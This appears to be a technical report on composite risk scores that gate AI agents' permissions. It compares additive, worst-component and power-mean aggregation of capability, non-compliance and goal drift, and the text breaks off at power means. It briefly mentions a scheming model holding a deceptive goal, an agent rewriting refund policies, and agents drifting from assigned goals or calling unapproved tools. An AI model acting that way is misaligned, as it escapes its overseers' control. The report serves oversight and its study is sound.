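# Compensatory and non-compensatory aggregation in composite risk scores for AI agents

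## What a composite risk score for an AI agent contains

A composite risk score for an AI agent is a number that an operator computes from several measurements of the agent and uses to decide how much freedom to give it. The measurements might include what the agent has access to, how often it has broken its rules, and how far it strays from its task. The operator combines them using an aggregation rule, which determines whether a good enough record can offset dangerous access.

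An AI agent here means a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as answer questions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes agents as systems that use a language model to reason through a problem, plan a course of action, use tools and execute tasks. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that queries a database, transfers money or runs a command on a server. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) listed booking flights, executing trades, writing code and managing infrastructure among the tasks agents were already doing autonomously.

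### Why operators want one number

Reading every agent's logs is impractical for someone who runs hundreds of agents, and even a summary gets unwieldy if it has many parts. For this reason, the evaluation framework *AgentAudit* (2026) combines its ten scores for each agent into one, while keeping the ten for diagnosis.

The other reason is that the decisions that depend on the score are discrete. The agent either may make the transfer or may not, and software often has to decide before the action runs. A number with cut-offs lets it do so. *KYA*, an open-source trust layer for agents (Quadri, 2026), divides a 0 to 100 risk score into four bands. An agent scoring up to 29 may run unattended in a sandbox (an isolated environment), one scoring 30 to 59 goes into routine use with standard monitoring, one scoring 60 to 84 needs closer review, and one scoring 85 or more needs explicit approval.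 AEGIS, another governance design, ties its bands to the outcomes allow, constrain, escalate and deny, with denial starting at 81. A score of 82 therefore leads to closer review in KYA and denial in AEGIS, though the two scores add up different things and their cut-offs are not really comparable. The rest of this report calls a band of scores tied to a decision a tier.

Instead of a trust score, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes named states such as normal, restricted and quarantined, with fixed triggers for moving between them, on the grounds that operators can understand and audit a state more easily than an opaque score. The complaint about opacity is fair, but the designer still has to decide how to combine the evidence. For example, if repeated policy denials put an agent into the restricted state whatever else it has done, the designer has decided that good conduct elsewhere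 cannot offset the denials.

### Inherent capability risk

The first component is the harm that an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy would let it do, regardless of its past conduct. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists three factors in this kind of risk: the scope of the agent's possible actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. An operator can assess all three from an inventory before the agent acts.

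*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores 17 simulated agents by combining ratings for impact and autonomy with a score for the tools each agent holds. A trade-execution agent scores 35.20 and an internal data retriever scores 3.20. Each read-only tool adds half a point, but the tool score is capped at 20, so an agent with 60 read-only tools gets a tool score of 20 instead of 30. Without a cap, a long list of harmless tools would make an agent appear powerful.

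A more detailed example is the Agency-Risk Index, which Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework for governing agents while they run, use to decide how closely to watch each agent. The index has three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it carries over from one session to the next). Each dimension has four criteria, and an assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3. On the criterion of decision authority, for instance, an agent gets 0 if a human must approve every action, 1 if it handles routine tasks alone, 2 if it escalates only exceptional cases, and 3 if it decides everything itself and reports afterwards. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the agent's total points on autonomy, adaptability and continuity, the index is

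$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A/12 + B/12 + C/12}{3}$$

Each dimension has four criteria worth at most 3 points each, for a maximum of 12, so the three terms and the index all range from 0 to 1. The index equals the total of the twelve scores divided by 36. Wang and colleagues describe this as weighting the dimensions equally rather than the individual criteria, but the two are equivalent because every dimension has four criteria. An index up to 0.25 means basic agency, up to 0.50 a semi-agentic system, up to 0.75 a highly capable agent, and above that a fully agentic one. Agents in higher tiers get more controls and more frequent monitoring.

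The index measures how independently an agent works, but it has no criterion for what the agent's tools can affect. For example, suppose a payments agent can empty an account but follows a fixed script. It plans two or three steps ahead (1), cannot change its goals (0), uses its tools in a set order (1) and pays without asking anyone (3), so it scores 5 for autonomy. It never adapts, so it scores 0 for adaptation. If it keeps simple session memory and scores 1 on each continuity criterion, its total is 9 out of 36. This gives an index of 0.25, which puts the agent in the lowest tier.

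A usable capability component therefore needs an inventory of access as well. Quadri's static score takes more account of access. It adds 4 points for each tool that can write data, 8 for each tool reserved for administrators, 30 if no human oversees the agent, and up to 60 for the sensitivity of the data. These weights come from governance literature, internal attack tests and expert judgement, and Quadri does not claim that they are optimal. There is also little evidence that a higher Agency-Risk Index means more harm. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but they measured how well the framework detects violations and intervenes.

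Capability and conduct are also harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In one MI9 illustration, a customer-support agent starts rewriting the company's refund policies during live chats, and the system recalculates the agent's index at 0.71. The behaviour shows that the agent had more latitude than anyone had written down. It presumably also breaches the agent's rules, so an operator who isn't careful will count it twice, once as capability and once as conduct.

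### Behavioural compliance

Compliance is how closely an agent's recorded actions followed its rules and permissions. The simplest measure is a rate, such as the share of tasks without a violation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates this share by having a language model check each task in a test run against a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data. Subtracting the share from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a non-compliance value on the risk scale, so an agent that breaks a rule in 2 of 100 tasks scores 2.

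Counting the severity of violations makes a large difference to the score. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violating task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Suppose an agent breaks a minor rule in 60 tasks out of 100. Its non-compliance is 60 by rate alone, but 60 × 0.25, or 15, with severity included, so the same behavior is scored as rather good instead of bad. Severity also depends partly on what the agent has access to, so including it indirectly counts some of the capability component.

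Other systems count events. Quadri's runtime score adds up refused tool calls, attempts to use tools outside the agent's approved list, data leaks and similar incidents, over 24 hours by default. Each count $c$ enters as $\log_2(1+c)$, so ten incidents of one kind weigh about three and a half times as much as one. Counting attempts catches an agent that tried something forbidden and failed. But raw counts give better scores to agents that do little, so an agent that has been idle all day gets a perfect score.

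New agents raise the same difficulty because they have no record. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) starts every agent at the maximum trust score of 100 and deducts penalties. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for its governance toolkit, uses a default of 500 out of 1,000. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, an unknown agent would score 0 under the first method and 50 under the second. The second seems more sensible for a score that might unlock dangerous permissions, since a new agent lacks the evidence that ten thousand clean tasks would provide.

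### Goal consistency

The third component is how steadily an agent pursues the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from that goal over time. The experiments give agents long tasks, some with more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of context, expose them to competing goals, and measure how far their choices depart from a neutral baseline. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, and some drifted much more than others.

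Newer agents do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a simulated hedge fund kept to the goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct course. A consistency value from solo tests may therefore be too high for an agent that takes over work from others.

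These measurements need a staged experiment. For an agent already in service, Wang and colleagues build a baseline from its own logs: for each goal, how often each type of event occurs. They then compare recent behaviour with the baseline using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two frequency distributions. If $b_i$ is the baseline share of event type $i$, $c_i$ the current share and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

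$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \log_2\frac{b_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i \log_2\frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, so multiplying by 100 puts it on the risk scale. The scale is not intuitive, though. If an agent's actions shift from 90% reads and 10% writes to an even split, most operators would want to know, but the divergence is only about 0.15, which gives an inconsistency of 15.

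An agent can also pursue a bad goal consistently. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* points out that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, becomes more dangerous if it can hold to a deceptive goal over a long period. Low inconsistency is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the operator has reason to trust the goal.

### Does anyone add the three together?

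MI9 measures all three components but doesn't contain a formula that adds them. Its Agency-Risk Index covers only capability. Violations and drift go to a separate controller, which selects one of four levels of containment and responds more severely to agents in higher tiers.

Quadri comes closest, adding the static score to the runtime misbehaviour score and capping the total at 100, but it has no term for goal consistency. The formula in AEGIS (2026) also adds capability risk to a term for past behaviour and omits goal consistency. Other scores leave out more. The cross-vendor trust score has no term for what the agent could do. It is a weighted sum of penalties, including those for drift from an approved baseline, breaches of scope and unstable output, and operators can tune the default weights. The weighted sum in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) covers features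 of the system such as autonomy, reversibility and blast radius (how far damage would spread), but not its past behaviour.

A weighted sum of capability, non-compliance and goal inconsistency is therefore a stylised formula. Each of its parts is used somewhere, but none of these frameworks combines them this way.

### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Statisticians call a number built from several indicators a composite indicator. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (Corrente, Greco and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a unit's results on each criterion and returns one score. According to the paper, the basic question about any such function is whether it is compensatory.

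Under a compensatory rule, a good enough result on one component can make up for a bad result on another. One example is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess consciousness after a brain injury. The doctor scores eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then adds the three, so a point on one test counts as much as a point on any other. One patient opens her eyes only in response to pain (2), talks confusedly (4) and pulls away from pain (4). Another opens his eyes spontaneously (4), but utters inappropriate words (3) and flexes abnormally (3). Both score 10, and both count as moderate cases.

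Under a non-compensatory rule, good results elsewhere cannot make up for certain bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues apply such a rule to safety. They average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score but treat safety as a separate hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well.

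The meaning of a weight depends on whether the aggregation rule is compensatory. As Corrente and colleagues note, weights in a compensatory rule are trade-offs, which set how much of one component offsets a given amount of another. In a non-compensatory rule, they express only relative importance. An operator who gives capability a high weight because it "matters most" may be thinking of importance, even though a compensatory formula uses that weight to set a trade-off.

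On a risk scale, higher is worse, so an agent's worst component is the one with the maximum value. On a safety or trust scale, higher is better, so the worst component has the minimum value. Microsoft's trust score, for example, runs from 0 to 1,000, with high scores for trusted agents, and by default the system revokes an agent that drops below 300. Subtracting a risk value from 100 converts it to a safety value on the same range. Risks of 95, 2 and 3 become safety values of 5, 98 and 97, so the maximum risk and the minimum safety value belong to the same component. If someone applies the minimum from a trust-score rule to these risk scores, they will get 2, which is the agent's lowest risk instead of its highest. Unless the text says otherwise, all component values from here on are risks from 0 to 100, with higher worse.

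### Three agents

Three invented agents will serve to compare the rules.

| Agent | Work | Capability | Non-compliance | Goal inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Administers payments | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | Drafts reports, read-only access | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| R | Middling in access and conduct | 50 | 40 | 40 |

P has an almost clean record but could do a great deal of damage. Its 95 reflects access to money as well as autonomy, so it is not equivalent to an Agency-Risk Index of 0.95. Q breaks at least one rule in well over half its tasks and often loses track of what it is doing, but it cannot alter anything it reads. R falls between P and Q on every component.

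Where a rule uses weights, capability gets 0.4 and the other two components get 0.3 each. An agent with a total below 40 can act alone. A human must approve the agent's actions if the total is at least 40 but below 70, and the system blocks the agent if the total is 70 or more. The weights and cut-offs are illustrative, like the component values, though the general shape resembles the published bands.

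The choice of rule matters because of P. Of the three agents, P has given its operator the least cause for complaint, but its first serious failure would cost the most. Choosing a rule means deciding whether P's good conduct should count towards letting it move money without a human check, and if so, how much.

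## Adding components with fixed weights

The simplest rule multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. If $c$ is an agent's inherent capability risk, $n$ its non-compliance and $g$ its goal inconsistency, the score is

$$S = w_c\,c + w_n\,n + w_g\,g, \qquad w_c + w_n + w_g = 1$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the score stays between 0 and 100. With weights of 0.4 for capability and 0.3 for each of the other two components, the three agents score as follows.

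| Agent | From capability | From non-compliance | From inconsistency | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 39.5 | Acts alone |
| Q | 8.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 41.0 | Human approval |
| R | 20.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 44.0 | Human approval |

P, which can make payments, is the only one of the three agents that may act without approval. Q needs approval to draft a report from data it cannot alter. P passes narrowly. If its non-compliance rose from 2 to 4, its score would be 40.1 and it would also need approval, though it would still rank as the safest of the three.

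*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates an agent's action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, takes a weighted average and rescales it to run from 0 to 100. Under its sample cut-offs, the system automatically approves actions that score up to 30, applies mitigations between 30 and 60, and escalates to a human above 60. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, calculates a safety score as a weighted sum of whether the agent avoided an unsafe outcome, showed awareness of the threat and did useful work, so usefulness can make up for some harm. But in one group of tasks, where the danger comes from the agent's own way of solving the problem, the outcome gets all the weight, so nothing can offset an unsafe one.

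### Trade-off rates

Suppose an agent gains $\Delta c$ points of capability risk while its non-compliance falls by $\Delta n$. Its score stays the same if $w_c\,\Delta c = w_n\,\Delta n$, so the trade-off rate is

$$\frac{\Delta n}{\Delta c} = \frac{w_c}{w_n} = \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 1.33$$

A 10-point rise in capability cancels a fall of about 13.3 points in either non-compliance or goal inconsistency. A rise in one of these two conduct components cancels an equal fall in the other.

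This rate is the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 20 to 30 might mean giving a report writer a second database to read, and going from 85 to 95 might mean letting a payments agent raise its own spending limit, but either step is offset by the same 13.3 points of good conduct. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule fully compensatory when the rate is constant.

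By choosing the weights, the operator also agrees to large trades between components. The step from Q's access to P's is 75 points of capability, which offsets exactly 100 points of non-compliance. If one agent has capability 20 and breaks a rule in every task, another has capability 95 and never breaks one, and both have perfect goal consistency, then both score 38 and both act alone. An operator who objects to either result needs different weights or a different rule.

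The total also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. An agent rated 39.5 on every component would get the same total as P. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer a partial remedy, an optional concentration coefficient equal to 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the ratings. It runs from 0 for perfectly even risk to 100. It is about 91 for P, 35 for Q and 10 for R, which clearly separates P from the other two. They recommend a targeted review when a low total goes with concentrated risk. However, their sample cut-offs use only the total, so the coefficient doesn't affect the decision unless the operator also takes it into account.

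### How far one component can raise the score

If one component has weight $w$ and stands at its maximum of 100 while the others are 0, the score is $100w$. The component cannot go higher, so $100w$ is the most it can ever contribute. For capability that is 40 points, and the system blocks an agent at 70. Capability alone can therefore never block an agent. The other 30 points have to come from conduct, which requires

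$$0.3\,(n+g) \ge 30, \quad\text{so}\quad n+g \ge 100$$

An agent with the most dangerous access possible would have to score 50 on both non-compliance and inconsistency, or have an equally bad combination of scores, before the system stopped it.

Even the requirement for human approval is hard to trigger. An agent with capability 99 and a spotless record scores 39.6, so it may act without approval. Such cases are likely to become more common as agents' conduct improves. On simulated customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable models from each provider had the highest compliance scores. As $n$ and $g$ approach 0, the score approaches $0.4c$, and every agent with capability below 100 may then act without approval.

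The same bound applies to AURA. With four equally weighted dimensions, an action with the worst possible rating on one and zero on the rest scores 25, which is low enough for automatic approval under the sample cut-offs. Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest, as one option, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to field-specific dimensions and 10% to risks specific to the action. The action-specific risks together can then add at most 10 points.

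An operator could try to turn capability into a veto by raising its weight. Suppose the aim is to block every agent whose capability is at least $v$, with blocking at a score of $T$. The hardest case is an agent with perfect conduct, which scores $w_c v$, so the weight must satisfy

$$w_c \ge \frac{T}{v}$$

For $v = 95$ and $T = 70$ this gives 0.737. If the operator sets the weight to 0.74 and splits the remaining 0.26 evenly, P scores about 71 and the system blocks it. But conduct now has little effect on the score. Q drops to 29.1 and acts alone. An agent with Q's access that broke a rule in every task and scored 90 for inconsistency would score 39.5 and also act alone. No other component could have a veto as well, because each veto needs a weight of at least 0.7 and the weights must sum to 1.

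A smaller capability weight is enough to force human approval. With a weight of 0.43, any agent with P's access scores 40 or above, whatever its conduct. But if the remaining weight is split evenly among the other components, the change also lowers Q's score to 39.95, which lets Q act without approval.

Another fix could be to change the component itself, for example by recording any capability above 90 as 100. P would then score 41.5 and need approval. It still could not be blocked for its access, because the component contributes at most 40 to the score. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note more generally that other indicators can offset a limit built into one indicator's scale if the indicators are then combined with an arithmetic mean.

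### When a sum can represent an operator's preferences

The problems so far could come from wrong weights, but it may also be that no sum would rank agents as a careful operator would. Decision theorists have worked out exactly when a sum can match a given ranking. The economist Gerard Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Wakker extended it in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988).

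Suppose the operator can compare any two agents, never prefers them in a circle, and does not change preference abruptly when a component changes by a hair. Suppose also that at least three components matter. Then there are continuous functions $v_c$, $v_n$ and $v_g$ whose sum

$$V = v_c(c) + v_n(n) + v_g(g)$$

ranks all agents as the operator does if, and only if, the operator's preferences meet one more condition, mutual preferential independence.

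The condition is that if two agents share a value on some component and the operator prefers one of them, changing the shared value must not change that preference. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives essentially this definition and names Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives among the classic works. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) puts the condition in terms of trade-offs, where the rate at which someone exchanges some attributes for others must not depend on the remaining attributes. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives an example of how preferences can interact. A buyer who gets a house cheaply can use the extra space for parties, but if the house is expensive, there is no money left for parties and the extra space only adds cleaning.

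A test on agents can compare an obedient agent, with non-compliance 10 and inconsistency 40, to a steady agent, with non-compliance 30 and inconsistency 10. If both have read-only access, with capability 20, the operator prefers the steady one, because violations do little damage there while an agent that loses track of its task writes useless reports. If both have P's access, with capability 95, many operators would prefer the obedient one, because a violation might be an unauthorised payment, while a lapse of attention mostly delays a legitimate one.

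No sum can represent both preferences. To rank the steady agent as less risky, the sum must satisfy

$$v_c(c) + v_n(30) + v_g(10) < v_c(c) + v_n(10) + v_g(40)$$

and the capability term is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Whichever way the comparison goes at capability 20, it goes the same way at 95. With the illustrative weights, the steady agent comes out 3 points safer at every level of access. Changing the weights can only make the obedient agent safer at every level instead.

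An operator can check for this problem before building a score. The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) says that if the answer to a question about one criterion is "it depends on" another, that is a sign the two are not independent. An operator asked how bad a rule violation is will probably say that it depends on what the agent can access.

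Fixed weights require stronger assumptions than Debreu's theorem. The theorem allows each component's function to curve, so the last few points of capability can count for more than the first few, but in a weighted sum every function must be linear. With two components, as in Quadri's sum of a static and a runtime score, preferential independence is not sufficient for an additive score. Wakker's version of the theorem for this case also requires the Thomsen condition, under which certain pairs of indifferences must imply a third.

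Some models don't have this restriction. In the generalised additive model that Fishburn proposed in 1967, a term can depend on several components together, as in $f(c,n) + h(g)$. The function $f$ could make each violation count for more when the agent has more access, which would accommodate the operator above. However, the operator would have to specify how bad every combination of access and non-compliance is, instead of choosing one weight for access and one for non-compliance.

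When outcomes are uncertain, adding components requires a much stronger condition, additive independence, which *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) describes. It requires indifference between any two gambles in which each component, taken separately, has the same probability distribution, however the components are paired. Suppose an operator has a payments job (capability 95) and a read-only job (capability 20), and two agents with non-compliance of 2 and 60 and no inconsistency. The next task is equally likely to go to either job. If the agent with non-compliance of 60 has the payments job, the two scores are 56 and 8.6. If it has the read-only job, they are 26 and 38.6. The average is 32.3 both times, so the two assignments are equally risky by the additive score. That is hard to accept, and it is a good reason to doubt that the score tracks expected damage.

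Health economists faced a similar problem when combining length and quality of life. Morton explains that a life extension of zero length has no value however good the health, so it makes no sense to add credit for health regardless of duration. Health economists instead multiply length by quality, as risk analysts multiply probability by harm.

### Why weights do not measure importance

The rate at which one variable makes up for another is the ratio of the score's partial derivatives with respect to those variables. In a weighted sum, these derivatives are the weights, so a weight can only be part of a trade-off rate. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that it is therefore a mistake to treat a weight in such a sum as the relative importance of a context or dimension, which is how Satta Chiris and Mishra define it.

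A trade-off rate changes with the units of measurement, even when the importance of each component stays the same. In an example from Munda and Nardo, a country can make up for losing one percentage point of protected species with another €100 million of national income. If the country has a million people, that is €100 per head. Measuring income per head therefore requires the weight on income to be a million times larger relative to the weight on species, though income is no more important than before.

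Putting every component on a scale from 0 to 100 does not solve the problem, because there is more than one way to do it. The scores below use the same three agents and weights. The second row divides each component by its highest value among the three agents. The third row uses min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100.

| Scaling | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 39.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
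| Divided by the highest value | 42.8 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| Min-max | 40.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

On the original values, R is the riskiest agent. Under either rescaling, Q is the riskiest and P is no longer allowed to act alone. The rescaling changes the size of a point on each component, even though the weights and the agents stay the same. Inconsistency runs only from 3 to 50 among these agents, so min-max scaling stretches its range from 47 points to 100, while it stretches capability's range from 75 points to 100. Ten original points of capability now cancel 8.4 original points of inconsistency instead of 13.3.

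To keep the old trade-offs, the operator would have to multiply each weight by its component's range and rescale the results to sum to 1. That gives weights of about 0.49, 0.28 and 0.23 and restores the original order. Min-max scaling also makes an agent's score depend on which other agents are included, since a new agent with extreme values can change all the other scores. Fixed endpoints avoid this, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend them for comparisons over time.

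The British guidance says that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. It recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the difference between the best and worst option on each criterion matters. The criterion whose difference matters most gets a weight of 100, and the others get weights relative to it. Safety is highly important to a family buying a car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does not help the family choose between them.

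This works for choosing among options, as the guidance intends, but it is poorly suited to setting permissions. In a fleet where every agent has capability between 90 and 95, the swing is tiny, so capability would get a low weight. That is reasonable for picking the best agent. But when the operator is deciding whether any of them should act alone, the low weight removes the main reason to refuse, which is that they are all highly capable.

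Munda and Nardo favour asking the operator directly about trade-offs. The operator compares two agents that differ on two components and adjusts one value until neither agent seems preferable. Suppose the operator would accept 10 more points of capability only in return for 40 fewer points of non-compliance or 40 fewer points of inconsistency. Then $w_c = 4w_n = 4w_g$, and since the weights sum to 1, capability gets 0.67 and the others 0.17 each. P now scores about 64 and needs human approval. The method is laborious, and it requires component values with no uncertainty, which few operators could promise for an estimate of goal drift.

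### Adding ordinal ratings

Any trade-off rate assumes that points measure amounts, but many ratings of agents are ordinal, meaning that the numbers only rank the levels. In the Agency-Risk Index of Wang and colleagues, the step from 2 to 3 on decision authority removes the last human check before the agent acts. On memory, the same step adds a hierarchy and knowledge consolidation to memory that already persists between sessions. These descriptions don't imply that the two steps add the same risk, but the index adds one point for each.

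The numbers assigned to the levels can decide the ranking. Suppose one agent scores 3 for decision authority and 0 for memory, and another scores 2 for both. The totals are 3 and 4, so the second looks riskier. If the assessor had numbered the four levels 0, 1, 2 and 5 instead of 0 to 3, keeping their order, the totals would be 5 and 4 and the first would look riskier. The only comparisons that hold under every such renumbering are those where one agent is at least as bad as the other on every criterion, and an assessor can make those without adding the scores.

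Rubrics that combine likelihood and severity have the same weakness. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades an agent's tool calls from 3 for no risk down to 0 for a likely severe outcome. A likely mild outcome and a possible severe one both get 1. If an operator averages these grades over two runs, an agent with one riskless run and one likely severe outcome gets 1.5, which is a safer score than the 1 given to an agent with two likely mild outcomes.

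Operators can avoid some of this by tying the levels to quantities, such as the money an agent could move before anyone noticed. Munda and Nardo require at least an interval scale, where equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured.

### The case for adding

Despite this, weighted sums remain the most common aggregation rule for composite indicators, and for good reasons. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, concede that preferential independence is very difficult to achieve in practice, but describe linear rules as intuitive and easy to use. Anyone can see that 38 of P's 39.5 points come from its access, so an engineer who disagrees with the result knows which number to dispute.

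The sum also reflects improvements in every component with a positive weight, so a team that halves an agent's violations will see its score improve. If the score depended only on the worst component, P's operator could let P's conduct get much worse before the score changed.

However, the weights can be opaque even when the arithmetic is transparent. The British guidance rejects "simple scoring and weighting" as lacking transparency and objectivity because the method does not fully examine the trade-offs.

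The best argument for adding is empirical. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared expert judgement with linear models whose weights had not been optimised, which he called improper. Some of these models had equal weights, and others had random weights with the right sign. For each study, he averaged the results of 10,000 random models. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

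| What was to be predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

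Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Dawes attributes this to people being good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. Equal weights also beat regression, which fits the weights to past data, in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Fitted weights are unstable unless there are 15 or 20 observations for each predictor.

The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. No weighted sum of the three components could reproduce these values exactly, but an equally weighted sum correlated with them at 0.97. So a sum can be a good approximation even when the components interact.

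Dawes requires that the analyst standardise the variables first and that each variable relate to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Capability, non-compliance and inconsistency probably meet the second condition, since more access or worse conduct rarely makes an agent safer. An operator who has never had a serious incident has no outcomes to fit weights to, and improper models are meant for such cases. An equally weighted sum is hard to improve on for deciding which of forty read-only agents to review first.

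### Rare and severe harm

The evidence is weaker for decisions about agents like P. Dawes's outcomes were grades, ratings and diagnoses, where mistakes were of broadly similar size. He conceded that these outcomes were short-term, but replied that nobody had given a reason to expect different results for other outcomes. Losses from AI agents can differ by orders of magnitude, which is such a reason. Correlation averages over all cases, so misplacing one agent in a thousand hardly changes it, even if that agent has access to the bank account.

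Remus and Jenicke had already objected that correlation ignores how much harm different mistakes do. Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places, for example, needs only a good ranking of its applicants. He also complained that the critics had not said how harmful the mistakes were. Neither reply answers the objection for permissions. An operator can refuse to let any of the agents act alone, so it has to decide whether P is safe enough, and ranking first among three does not settle that. The harms are also known in this case. Wrongly restricting Q delays a report, while wrongly trusting P may lose the money. Capability risk is largely a measure of the harm that misplaced trust could do, and the additive rule lets good conduct offset it at a fixed rate.

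The reassuring finding that weights hardly matter also has a limit. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and have correlation $\rho$, the correlation between the sums $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ is

$$\frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}$$

For uncorrelated components this is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. He warns that the result may not hold when components are negatively correlated, and under the formula the correlation falls to 0.50 at $\rho = -0.5$ and to zero at $\rho = -0.8$. Sensible operators create such a negative correlation by giving dangerous access to agents with clean records, and the better they do this, the more the ranking depends on the weights.

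Dawes's most practical example has a similar limit. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted new ammunition, but the city could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each and gave the three ratings equal weight. The bullet they found had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so any positive weights would have favoured it over the old one. None of P, Q and R is at least as good as another on all three components, so the weights determine how much of P's danger its good record offsets.

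## Scoring by the worst component, and the rules between sum and worst

An operator who does not want a clean record to offset dangerous access can score each agent by its worst component alone. On the risk scale this is the maximum:

$$S = \max(c,\,n,\,g)$$

P scores 95, Q 60 and R 50. With the same cut-offs, the system blocks P, while Q and R need human approval. Additive scoring ranked the agents in the reverse order, with R the riskiest and P the safest. On a safety scale, the rule takes the minimum instead, which gives 5 for P, 40 for Q and 50 for R.

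American federal agencies rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability separately for each computer system, as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings is the risk level of the whole system, according to *FIPS 199*, Clayton State University's guide to the federal standard of that name. A system rated low for confidentiality and integrity but high for availability is therefore a high-risk system. *Selecting security control baselines* calls the highest rating the high water mark, and agencies use it to choose the system's security controls.

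One justification for such rules comes from Liebig's law of the minimum, an agricultural principle that da Silva Vieira and colleagues discuss. Under this law, the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth, and adding more of the others does not help. The analogy fits agents only partly, because a crop needs every nutrient, but a single good component can by itself make an agent fairly harmless. Q constantly breaks its rules but cannot alter anything it reads, so a score of 60 may well overstate the danger.

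### What the maximum ignores

Improving any component other than the worst leaves the score unchanged. If Q's developers reduced its goal inconsistency from 50 to 0, Q would still score 60. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applies several aggregation rules to the abilities of AI models and calls the minimum "too sparse to be practical" for this reason.

Deterioration outside the worst component can also leave the score unchanged, which is a more serious problem in a safety score. P's non-compliance could rise from 2 to 95 without changing its score. Q breaks a rule in more than half its tasks, yet its capability could rise from 20 to 60, giving it much more access, and its score would stay at 60. The additive rule would raise Q's score from 41 to 57.

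Taking the maximum also requires comparable scales, since 60 for conduct has to be as bad as 60 for access. It is doubtful that the measures described earlier meet this requirement. If all of Q's violations were minor, counting severity would reduce its non-compliance from 60 to 15, and its score would then be 50, the same as R's. The divergence measure of goal drift, by contrast, has such low values that even a worrying change will rarely determine the score. Dividing each component by its highest value among the three agents gives P and Q scores of 100 and R a score of 80, and the system then blocks all three.

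Scoring by the worst component, which means taking the maximum risk score, does not require equal steps between rating levels. If each level, such as "high", is equally bad on every component, an operator can renumber the levels in any way that keeps their order without changing the ranking of agents. The maximum therefore suits ordinal ratings better than a sum does. However, the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

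### Power means

Between the sum and the maximum lies a family of rules called power means. With the same weights as before, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

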